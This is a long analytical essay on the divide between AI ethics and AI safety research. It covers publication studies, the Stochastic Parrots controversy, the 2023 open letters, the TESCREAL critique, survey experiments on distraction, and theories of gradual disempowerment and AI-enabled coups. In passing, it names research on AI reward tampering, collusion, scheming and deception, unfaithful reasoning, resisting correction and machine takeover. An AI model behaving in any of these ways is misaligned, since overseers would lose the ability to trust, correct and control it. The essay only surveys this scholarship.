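Ethics and safety papers can appear at the same conference and still cover different subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. One of them read the title and abstract of each, in random order, and labeled it with up to three kinds of risk. Almost half of the ethics papers, 843, dealt with bias in automated decisions. Some subjects appeared almost only in ethics papers, including software that manages workers, the unequal effects of AI on the environment, data that people never agreed to give, and the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision.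 Only safety papers dealt much with machines that improve themselves, agents that tamper with their own rewards, groups of AI agents that collude, or language models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer.

Both sides wrote about transparency, reproducibility, governance, malicious use and poor records of training data, but they often wanted different things from the same research. An ethicist might want an explanation that tells a rejected borrower what went wrong and what to change. A safety researcher would rather look inside the model and find the fault before anyone is rejected. The two sides also differ in method, since ethics papers often involve the people a system affects in designing or testing it, which safety papers almost never do.

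Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper over time, while ethics papers have not moved towards safety in the same way. To measure this, they used software to convert each paper into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. They think this may be a real convergence, but note that AI writing tools may also be making everyone's papers sound alike. In their October 2026 revision, they report the result in a supplement and warn that such figures are too coarse for detailed analysis.

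The two sides may now share more words without sharing more concerns, because both write about language models, whereas much older safety research was about robots and game-playing agents. Silva and Oduro's figures support this explanation. In 2020–22, 10.6 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and 11.3 per cent did in 2023–25, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers over the whole period.

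The size of that contrast depends partly on definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harm to people and groups, and they told the model not to count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as social harm. A paper that warned only in the abstract that AI might kill everyone would therefore count as mentioning no harm to people. But this can't explain most of the gap, because 37 per cent of safety papers described no harm at all.

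Silva and Oduro found that only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, dealt mainly with catastrophic risks. Of these, fourteen were about scheming and deception, eleven about testing for dangerous capabilities, two about controlling untrustworthy models and one about biological weapons. Almost three quarters of all safety papers were about looking inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave.

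The 1.3 per cent figure underestimates how much safety research concerns catastrophe. Each paper is counted under one main subject, so a paper on supervising machines cleverer than their supervisors goes under "scalable oversight" and is not among the 28. Including those papers and those on the theory of goal-directed agents would raise the share to about 8 per cent. The study also leaves out preprints and company reports, where much safety work appears. Still, someone who knew the field only from these conferences would have little idea that fear of extinction had inspired it.

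Silva and Oduro's main concern is race. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned it, and none named Black communities. Their definitions classify most research on racial bias as ethics, so they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, however those papers were labeled. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The others include papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. A filter that treats a dialect as abuse does not work as intended, so safety researchers have reason to care about such results even if they have no interest in the politics of race.

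### How often they discuss each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways a paper can relate to the other side. In radical confrontation, it attacks the other side's positions, for instance by arguing that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In disengagement, it ignores the other side. In compartmentalised coexistence, it presents both sides' concerns without discussing the tension between them, and in critical bridging, it tries to connect them through a shared problem. To count the papers of each kind, they had a language model score each paper on how directly it discusses the other field and how far it combines the two.

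The model put 95.4 per cent of the papers under disengagement. That left 72 papers for coexistence, 59 for bridging and 32 for confrontation.

The 95.4 per cent figure is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. An ethics paper that studies alignment, or a safety paper that covers fairness, counts as disengaged unless it also discusses the other community as a community. Few research papers on any subject do that. Without a comparison, such as how often papers on computer vision discuss the priorities of people who work on speech, nobody can tell whether 95.4 per cent is unusual. Researchers may also leave out the other community because they hold it in contempt, or because they have only eight pages to describe an experiment.

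Fewer than one paper in a hundred attacks the other side, and almost twice as many try to connect the two communities. People who know these communities from social media would probably have guessed the opposite. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their sample of papers may miss what happens on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, so the hostility may be as real as it looks but rarely reach research papers.

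### The critics nobody counted

All three studies use AI ethics to represent all critics of algorithmic power. None of them covers the books, essays and journals in which net critics and surveillance scholars publish, so they leave out Nettime, *Surveillance & Society* and the books of Gandy, Browne and Zuboff. The two conference counts also start in 2020, when *The Californian Ideology* was already 25 years old, so they can't show when the separation began.

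Adding the missing works to a network of co-authors would not help much, because many of these writers work alone and a book by one person creates no links. Zuboff would appear as an isolated dot even if every safety researcher had read her. A study of citations could show who reads whom, which co-authorship cannot, as Roytburg and Miller admit.

The ethics papers give some idea of how much of the older criticism the computer science conferences took up. Silva and Oduro classify 27 of their 4,226 ethics papers under surveillance and policing, and 58 under labour. Another 949 are about privacy, but these include technical methods for training a model without exposing anyone's data, which would not have met Gandy's concerns. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, 23 ethics papers deal with companies that process or trade personal data without permission, and 19 with polarisation and echo chambers.

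Surveillance scholars and net critics are therefore probably further from AI safety than AI ethics appears to be in these studies. They share fewer conferences with safety researchers, and even the field closest to them seldom writes about their main subjects. But such counts show only what a paper is about, not where its question came from. A statistician who asks whether a risk score treats two groups alike is working on a problem that Gandy described in 1993, perhaps without having heard of him.

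## What did the two sides dispute once they met?

The two communities have argued mostly in newspapers, open letters and interviews, so little of the dispute shows up in counts of research papers. The critics started it, telling the public from 2016 onward that worrying about superintelligence distracted people from harm that software was already doing. The safety side did not answer at length until 2023, when both sides were trying to advise governments.

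### Apex predators and photo labels

In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a June 2016 article for the New York Times, Kate Crawford described warnings from people like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom as hand-wringing that distracted from the sexism and racism engineers were building into ordinary software. She noted that the warnings had attracted millions of dollars and "spawned a multitude of conferences".

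In her 2016 New York Times article, Crawford pointed out that Google's photo app had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas and that Nikon's camera software had misread Asian faces as blinking. She also cited ProPublica's COMPAS investigation, published a month earlier. Crawford blamed the photo errors on training data, because a system that learns from pictures of mostly white people will do worse on everyone else. She ended by describing the loudest voices on superintelligence as "affluent white men" for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator".

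That may explain why the subject appeals to comfortable people, but a machine that nobody could control would also endanger people who already face discrimination.

That October, Crawford and Calo made a narrower argument in their *Nature* article *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI and noticed that hospitals and courts were using AI without agreed methods for assessing its lasting effects on people. They proposed "social-systems analyses" to fill the gap. Researchers might study how the relationship between doctors and patients changes when an app tells doctors whether patients take their medicine. They might also ask why rich investors have a right to understand automated decisions about their money, while poor people who apply for loans often never learn why the lender refused.

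Crawford and Calo were right that researchers were neglecting AI's effects on people such as patients and borrowers. They also claimed that fears about the future were distracting researchers from these effects, but hardly any researchers were working on superintelligence in 2016. More likely, most computer scientists didn't regard the effects as their subject.

Some people on the safety side soon tried to include the critics' concerns. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited experts on algorithmic bias to a conference at Asilomar in California. The conference's principles covered privacy and the use of AI in courts as well as self-improving machines.

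### Stochastic parrots

The next dispute began inside Google and involved no safety organisation, but it produced a text that both sides have argued about ever since. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked how big a language model could get before it was too big. (One of the colleagues was Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru and appears in the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".)

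Bender and colleagues began with the environment. By one estimate, training a single model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The 284 tonnes included a computationally intensive automated search for the best design. Training BERT, a more ordinary model of the time, took about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues also doubted that it was fair for people in the Maldives, who may lose their islands to the sea, to bear the harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, their own language.

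They then argued that a huge collection of internet text is not a fair sample of humanity, partly because young people and people in rich countries write more of it. It is also too large to document properly afterwards, a problem they called "documentation debt". They proposed budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much data as that budget could cover.

In the best-known part of the paper, Bender and colleagues argued that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in language models. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and a model's training data contains only the forms. Readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do when reading a person's words, so fluent errors can fool them. For example,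 in 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

Most of the harms in the paper do not depend on the claim about understanding. A model that understood every word could still repeat racist stereotypes, leak personal details from its training data or waste electricity. But the claim matters a great deal for AI safety, because a program that only recombines phrases is unlikely to make plans of its own. Someone who thinks language models are parrots will see little point in studying how to keep them under control. (How well the claim has held up is a separate matter.)

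Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper before it appeared. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reprints her account and that of Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research. Dean wrote that Google received the paper one day before the deadline, although it required two weeks for review, and that the paper ignored newer research on efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. By her account, a senior manager told her in a meeting two months later to retract it by the following week. She could hear the objections only if her manager read them to her from a confidential document, and she was not allowed to know who had written them.

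According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, which included being told the names of everyone the managers had consulted, and wrote that she would otherwise leave and work out an end date. Google said it accepted her resignation, and she lost access to her account. By these accounts, she offered to leave later and the company made her leave at once, which helps explain why they disagree about what to call her departure.

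Dean's objections sound like ordinary referee's comments, which the researchers could have addressed by adding some paragraphs and references. They don't explain very well why Google wanted the whole paper withdrawn. Fortune (2020) noted that the company was already using a large language model in its search engine.

### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 33,000 people eventually signed it. The letter's first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots* as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks.

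This was a poor use of the paper, which argued that language models don't have intelligence of that kind. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied nine days later. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but finding these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traces the harm to "the acts of people and corporations" that deploy automated systems, and calls for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

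The critics also distrusted the Future of Life Institute because they associated it with dreams of posthumans and space colonies. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation had been the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, and that some early signatures on the letter, including that of China's president, were fake.

The two sides wanted rather similar things from OpenAI that spring. Bender and colleagues had asked researchers to stop and think before building larger models, and a six-month pause, which no leading laboratory adopted, would have given them time to do so. But the two sides disagreed about the source of the danger. For critics who saw the companies as the danger, a pause would change little if the same companies resumed work in the seventh month. Better labour practices would not address the safety community's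 fear, because they would not make the machines easier to control.

At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak more freely.

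*Nature* responded with an editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. It said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editors' argument that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for AI and lets a few technology executives dominate the discussion of risk and regulation. Both worries are reasonable, but neither is a reason to think the risk of extinction is small.

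Some executives preferred the critics' argument. Swoboda and colleagues report that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems with AI deserved people's full attention. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risk at Britain's safety summit. In a public debate that June, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had no part in *Stochastic Parrots*, argued alongside Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, that existential risk was not real. Companies can evidently use either side's argument, so their support doesn't show which one is the distraction.

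### Hinton and Whittaker

Asked in a May 2023 interview about Gebru and others who had criticised Google before him, Hinton said their concerns were less existentially serious than the prospect of machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, the co-founder of AI Now and by then president of the messaging service Signal, complained that Hinton had not supported Gebru and Margaret Mitchell when they were taking real risks inside Google. In June she dismissed the danger of a machine takeover as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

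Even if Hinton should have supported his colleagues, he could still be right about the danger. But the complaint that he didn't support them helps explain the bitterness, because Gebru had lost her job over a paper about language models, and two years later governments were listening to Hinton, who had kept his job until he chose to leave.

In August Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that machines much smarter than people were a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, even though these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström points out that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later quoted this sentence without its final clause. *Whose Safety?* also left the clause out, in November 2026. Without it, Hinton seems to dismiss bias and discrimination, when he was calling them a lesser threat that still needed urgent action.

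Max Tegmark gave the critics better evidence when an interviewer asked him about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't help people who face more immediate harms, such as wrongful arrest.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The most ambitious attack on AI safety came in April 2024, when Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle" in *First Monday*. Torres had coined the acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism (the use of technology to alter human bodies and minds), Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks forward to intelligence spreading through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argued that these movements continue early twentieth-century eugenics and gave rise to both AI safety and the race to build AGI. Torres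 had belonged to these movements for ten years and had worked on AI safety.

The part about people is well documented, since Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg all moved in these circles. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, because their founders believed AGI would be a turning point in history. This improves on Shoshana Zuboff's description of technology as the puppet of economics, because a firm that cared only about profit would have had little reason to start work on AGI in 2010. Torres also thinks that almost nobody would be discussing AGI now without these ideologies, but that is harder to show, since I. J. Good was already writing about such machines in 1965.

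The evidence for a link with eugenics is uneven. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email about intelligence that he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. The email is relevant to anyone who relies on Bostrom's judgement about which lives matter. But it is little evidence about the views of a student who comes to alignment from a machine learning course and has never read a transhumanist. Effective altruism, another of the seven ideologies, spent its early years mainly on global poverty.

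These origins do matter where old values survive in a definition. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) points to a 2002 essay in which Bostrom counted it as an existential failure if humanity never reached technological maturity or never spread beyond Earth. By that standard, a fair and sustainable society that stayed on Earth would belong in the same category as nuclear holocaust. Most people would reject this if someone said it plainly, but they may not notice it in the word "existential". Swoboda and colleagues avoid the problem by using the word only for extinction, which removes these values from the definition but keeps the worry about losing control of machines.

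Who first had that worry does not determine whether it is justified. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of the statistics of correlation and regression, were leading eugenicists, and ProPublica used regression to test COMPAS for racial bias. If eugenic origins were enough to discredit a method, the critics would have to give up some of their best evidence, including ProPublica's analysis.

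Where an idea came from matters more when people ask others to take their word for it. Suppose a safety researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, and most of the colleagues who agree learned to think about the subject on the same few forums. An outsider should then give their agreement much less weight than the same number of independent opinions. The outsider has no such reason to discount an experiment that anyone can repeat.

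Häggström calls the TESCREAL paper's method "grievance archaeology", but he takes one of Torres's arguments seriously. Torres predicts that safety researchers will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment, and concludes that critics should not trust even those who now want to slow down. The conduct of the leading companies' heads supports this suspicion, since they signed the statement on extinction and kept racing. The prediction is almost impossible to test for other researchers, because nobody has solved alignment.

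Torres would also oppose a superintelligence that did exactly what its makers wanted, because Torres sees the whole project as Western and colonial. No advance in alignment could settle that disagreement. Safety researchers who answer only the charge about eugenics do not address this objection.

### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

The distraction argument claims that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Whether it does depends on how limited these resources are. Suppose a newspaper prints ten articles a month about AI, all on present harms. If four of the ten are given to extinction instead, only six on present harms remain. But if extinction interests readers so much that the editor prints 20 articles, six of them on extinction, then 14 are on present harms, four more than before. Häggström makes the same point about academic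 fields, and says that only evidence can show which case applies.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the version of the distraction argument that concerns public attention. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people. All participants lived in the United States, except for half of the second sample, who lived in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

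Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms. If they distracted people from those harms, the change would be negative.

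| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of 69 uncorrected tests would probably look statistically significant by chance. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 was significant. The only negative estimate just missed significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants also thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

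This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about discrimination or lost jobs, but it doesn't show the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also give every danger a high score, whereas an editor has to choose which ones go on the front page.

Study 3 was partly a replication of the first two, but no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. A small 2023 study by Friedrich, which Häggström cites, supports the same conclusion. Among 82 people, those who first answered questions about AI safety were more willing to support policies against bias. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, which suggests that extinction is not a very good way to get the public's attention.

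People on the safety side have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". The post also objects that Hoes promoted the paper with a phrase about "sci-fi doom", which at least suggests that she was not trying to help the safety side. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, is more careful. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

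### Money and regulation

The argument about money starts from the fact that the safety side's donors have far more to spend. Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society complained to Hendrix that groups tied to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked, "How much oxygen is that taking up?"

Whether AI safety funding came at the critics' expense depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation follows effective altruism, so without AI safety it would probably have bought more bed nets, not more audits of hiring software. The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept funding the critics as safety grew. In a 2023 study cited by Häggström and by Swoboda and colleagues, Erich Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the open letters. That increase could be due to ChatGPT as easily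 as to the letters, but a large diversion of money from ethics should still have left some trace. Ethics papers also kept their share of the main conferences while safety papers multiplied.

Talented people may be scarcer than money. A student can write only one thesis, and safety organisations offer fellowships and salaries that the critics' institutes can't match. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the students who chose safety would otherwise have studied discrimination.

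The distraction argument is most serious when it concerns regulation, because legislators have little time and companies have an interest in how they spend it. Swoboda and colleagues judge this version largely unsupported. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute.) They note that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He signed a different law on such models in 2025, so the example is dated, but that law didn't repeal the earlier ones. To show that legislators were distracted, a critic would need to find, for example, a rule against discrimination that they dropped to make room for one about catastrophe.

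Loi and colleagues instead offer evidence that safety donors had access to an influential Senate office. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and the next year Heinrich became one of the four senators who led the Senate's AI forums. This evidence doesn't show what the senators neglected as a result. They even asked Janet Haven for a statement to their forum on doomsday scenarios, and she used it to discuss present harms.

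Loi and colleagues also think existential risk is a comfortable subject for companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't. This argument applies only to rules that would take effect in the distant future, since a pause or a licensing system would cost the companies money immediately. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries such as tobacco have usually played down the dangers of their products, so it would be odd for AI firms to invent one. They also cite OpenAI employees who complained in 2024 that restrictive agreements kept them from warning regulators about safety risks. Their complaint resembles Gebru's account of Google, which suggests that companies dislike inconvenient criticism of either kind.

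The two sides' policies can conflict even when neither distracts from the other. If a government licensed only three companies to build the most capable models, it would have fewer laboratories to inspect and less of a race to worry about. But the rule would also give those companies enormous power, which a safety researcher might accept and a critic would probably call the worst possible outcome.

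### What safety researchers say about the critics

Häggström expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, and that the safety researchers he talked to almost never objected to the ethicists' actual work. He sympathises with the safety side, but the asymmetry he reports is plausible, partly because people with money and access to governments seldom need others to be quiet in order to be heard.

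Häggström's most forceful complaint is that the critics dismiss existential risk without arguing against it. Melanie Mitchell, for example, called it "just science fiction" in the 2023 debate. Häggström replies that a person in 1980 would have said the same about smartphones. Metcalf told Hendrix that the TESCREAL vision was "so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong", which is a poor answer to people who have set out their premises one by one, even if one dislikes their utopias.

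When critics do argue, they sometimes attack a claim the other side did not make. Bostrom argues that a machine might seek power as a means to whatever purpose it already has. Grba objects that software built to pursue a set goal could not, without human help, adopt domination as "the ultimate purpose", but Bostrom does not claim that it would. Grba makes a stronger objection when he says that Stuart Russell writes about aligning machines with human interests as if people's interests did not conflict.

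Häggström is wrong if he thinks critics have no better arguments, since David Thorstad, who also warns that existential risk distracts from present harms, has made several. Häggström also does what he complains about when he decides that the ethicists' arguments are weak and then looks for psychological causes. He suggests that people who see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that kills everyone alike. This mirrors Crawford's remark about affluent white men and is no better as evidence. More usefully, he advises safety advocates to talk less about distant generations and more about people now alive, because arguments about the far future make the danger sound less urgent than he thinks it is.

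Safety researchers also find the critics' remedies vague. They have some reason to, because when an interviewer asked about the way forward, Torres was not sure there was much left to do beyond "pointing the finger at who the responsible parties are". "Accountability" can also be vague until someone specifies who must answer to whom and what happens if they don't. But the complaint is unfair to *Stochastic Parrots*, whose documentation rule is specific enough for a company to follow or break. Safety advocates are also poorly placed to demand finished solutions, since Häggström admits that nobody has presented a convincing plan for alignment.

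Jenna Burrell, who edited the *First Monday* issue with Metcalf, offered another remedy. She told Hendrix that engineers should build AI for particular problems, such as diagnosing a disease, because people can understand and control a system much better when it has only one job. A safety researcher could fully agree. But somebody would have to stop companies from building general systems, which the pause letter sought to do for a six-month period.

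### Whose catastrophe?

By 2026 some critics were arguing less about whether the risk of extinction is real and more about who decides what counts as a catastrophe. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all humans. They argue that AI safety makes the same error when it classes a threat to everyone as a catastrophe but harm to Black people as merely bias.

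Their best evidence comes from AI companies' safety frameworks, in which a company promises to take precautions once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Most frameworks have no such threshold for racial discrimination, even if a model systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, jobs or the courts. Silva and Oduro argue that this omission also affects research, because the frameworks influence which tests people build and which work gets funded.

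This charge is more precise than the general one about distraction, and anyone can check it by reading the frameworks. But it doesn't show that thresholds for weapons displaced thresholds for discrimination. When companies wrote these documents, they were already subject to laws against discrimination, while hardly any law dealt with loss of control. Still, an employee who wants to delay the release of a biased model will find no grounds for doing so in most frameworks. Silva and Oduro mention two exceptions. Cohere's framework covers discriminatory results in ordinary use, and under Nvidia's, a model that could discriminate unlawfully at scale goes to an independent ethics committee.

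## What has brought the two sides together, and where has it failed?

Some scholars tried to reconcile the two communities years before the open letters of 2023 by arguing that their worries overlapped. Later efforts included joint conferences, and campaigners looked for demands both sides could support. The campaigners have had the clearest success, partly because they didn't ask anyone to agree on why AI is dangerous.

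### The first peacemakers

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and considered the divide between them less important than the one between researchers who develop AI out of intellectual curiosity and those who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists both want AI to benefit society, so Baum thought they could join forces to win over computer scientists who ignore consequences altogether.

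Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the two sets of issues are connected. For example, a city that buys software to rank welfare applicants has to decide who may inspect it and who can switch it off. If the city sets weak rules, it will probably still have them when it buys a far more capable system.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Because these questions are separate, someone can study today's software and still expect an extreme outcome.

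Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, took a more practical approach borrowed from law. In an "incompletely theorized agreement", people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, both sides could support a bill requiring companies to report serious failures of their AI systems without agreeing on whether extinction is plausible. A critic may hope to learn whose benefits a program wrongly cut off, while a safety researcher may hope to learn which models evaded their instructions. But they may disagree about the details, such as whether the public or only a government laboratory can read the reports.

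Most of these peacemakers came from the safety side. Baum ran an institute on global catastrophic risk, and Maas and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had run the White House's science office, were closer to the critics. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) pointed out that AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that technical research alone could not limit even the future dangers, because these also depend on the people and institutions around AI systems.

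Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* puts the editorial first on a reading list, so at least one of the critics' institutes wanted the word "safety" to cover its work too. It adds that safety engineers have long taken a sociotechnical approach. An engineer investigating a plane crash, for example, will look at the pilots' training and the airline's schedule as well as the engine.

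In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford where safety researchers talked with people who study fairness and accountability. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the meeting.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) argued in *AI Safety for Everyone* that the field was already broad. They reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and sorted them into eight groups by the risks they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest, "undesirable behavior", included work on agents that might resist correction. They concluded that nobody has to believe in existential risk to work on safety. That is true, but they searched for words such as "robust", so they were bound to find many papers on robustness. A paper on mislabelled training images is also no more relevant to a surveillance scholar than a paper on a hypothetical AI that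 turns everything into paperclips. This broader definition brings AI safety closer to ordinary engineering, but only slightly closer to the critics of algorithmic power.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

Other researchers have tried to explain how the harms that concern one side could lead to the catastrophe that concerns the other. The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposed an "accumulative" alternative, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

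The argument comes from systems analysis, which studies how trouble in one part of a network spreads to others. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it almost impossible to argue in public about facts. Criminals hijack poorly secured household devices to attack power grids. Government surveillance provokes resistance, which leads to more surveillance. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A country might cope with any one of these, but it would struggle to repair its power grid if nobody believed official announcements and millions of people were already out of work.

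Kasirzadeh cites a good deal of the critics' work, including books by Lyon, Zuboff and Crawford and the papers "Gender Shades" and "Stochastic Parrots", but mostly as evidence of particular hazards. Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism, for instance, appears in a note on military AI.

The theory gives safety researchers a reason to care about deepfakes and surveillance. But a critic might dislike that reason, because it values preventing present harms as a way to prevent collapse. Software that underpaid women for fifty years in a stable country would not count as a step towards collapse, and Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. The paper also leaves open how to tell when the harms have reached a dangerous level, which makes the theory hard to test.

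In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a different route, which doesn't need a collapse. David Krueger, the safety researcher who collected his colleagues' excuses for not publishing, is one of them. They start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. They think voting and shopping are part of the answer, but that it matters more that these institutions can't function without people. In America, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending.

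If AI does most of the work, people will lose their wages, and companies will have less reason to make what those people want. Governments will get their taxes from AI companies instead of workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to answer less to their citizens. A government with automated forces would also not have to worry that police or soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

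The obvious remedies can replace one problem with another. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would keep people from starving, but it would leave them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring the AI share of the economy and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect most such limits to delay the process at best, because companies and countries that ignore them will outcompete the rest. They say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

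This concedes a lot to the critics, because every machine in the story may do exactly what its owner wants, and aligning each system with its designers' intentions would still not be enough. It also challenges Barbrook and Cameron's assumption that machines would always need people to build and maintain them.

But Kulveit and colleagues hardly use the critics' work. They cite Kasirzadeh, the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt and a book on digital repression by Steven Feldstein, but not Wiener, Gandy, Lyon, Zuboff, Crawford or Gebru.

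Kulveit and colleagues call today's institutions "fairly aligned" with what people want and set aside whether they are just. This omission weakens their argument, because being needed protects people only if they can withhold their work. In Browne's history of New York's lantern laws, the city used people's labour and still treated them terribly. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that when factories automated in the twentieth century, unions could demand higher wages in return, but that most office workers today have no union to bargain for them. If the critics are right, metrics of disempowerment won't be enough, and workers need to organise while employers still need them.

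*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both theories for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption is a problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, since a country with mass unemployment and a failing grid may stop building data centres. It is less of a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, who describe an economy that could be booming.

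### Someone takes over

Neither of those accounts requires anyone to plan anything. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research group Forethought, deals with deliberate plots. It considers how the head of an AI company, a president or a general could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

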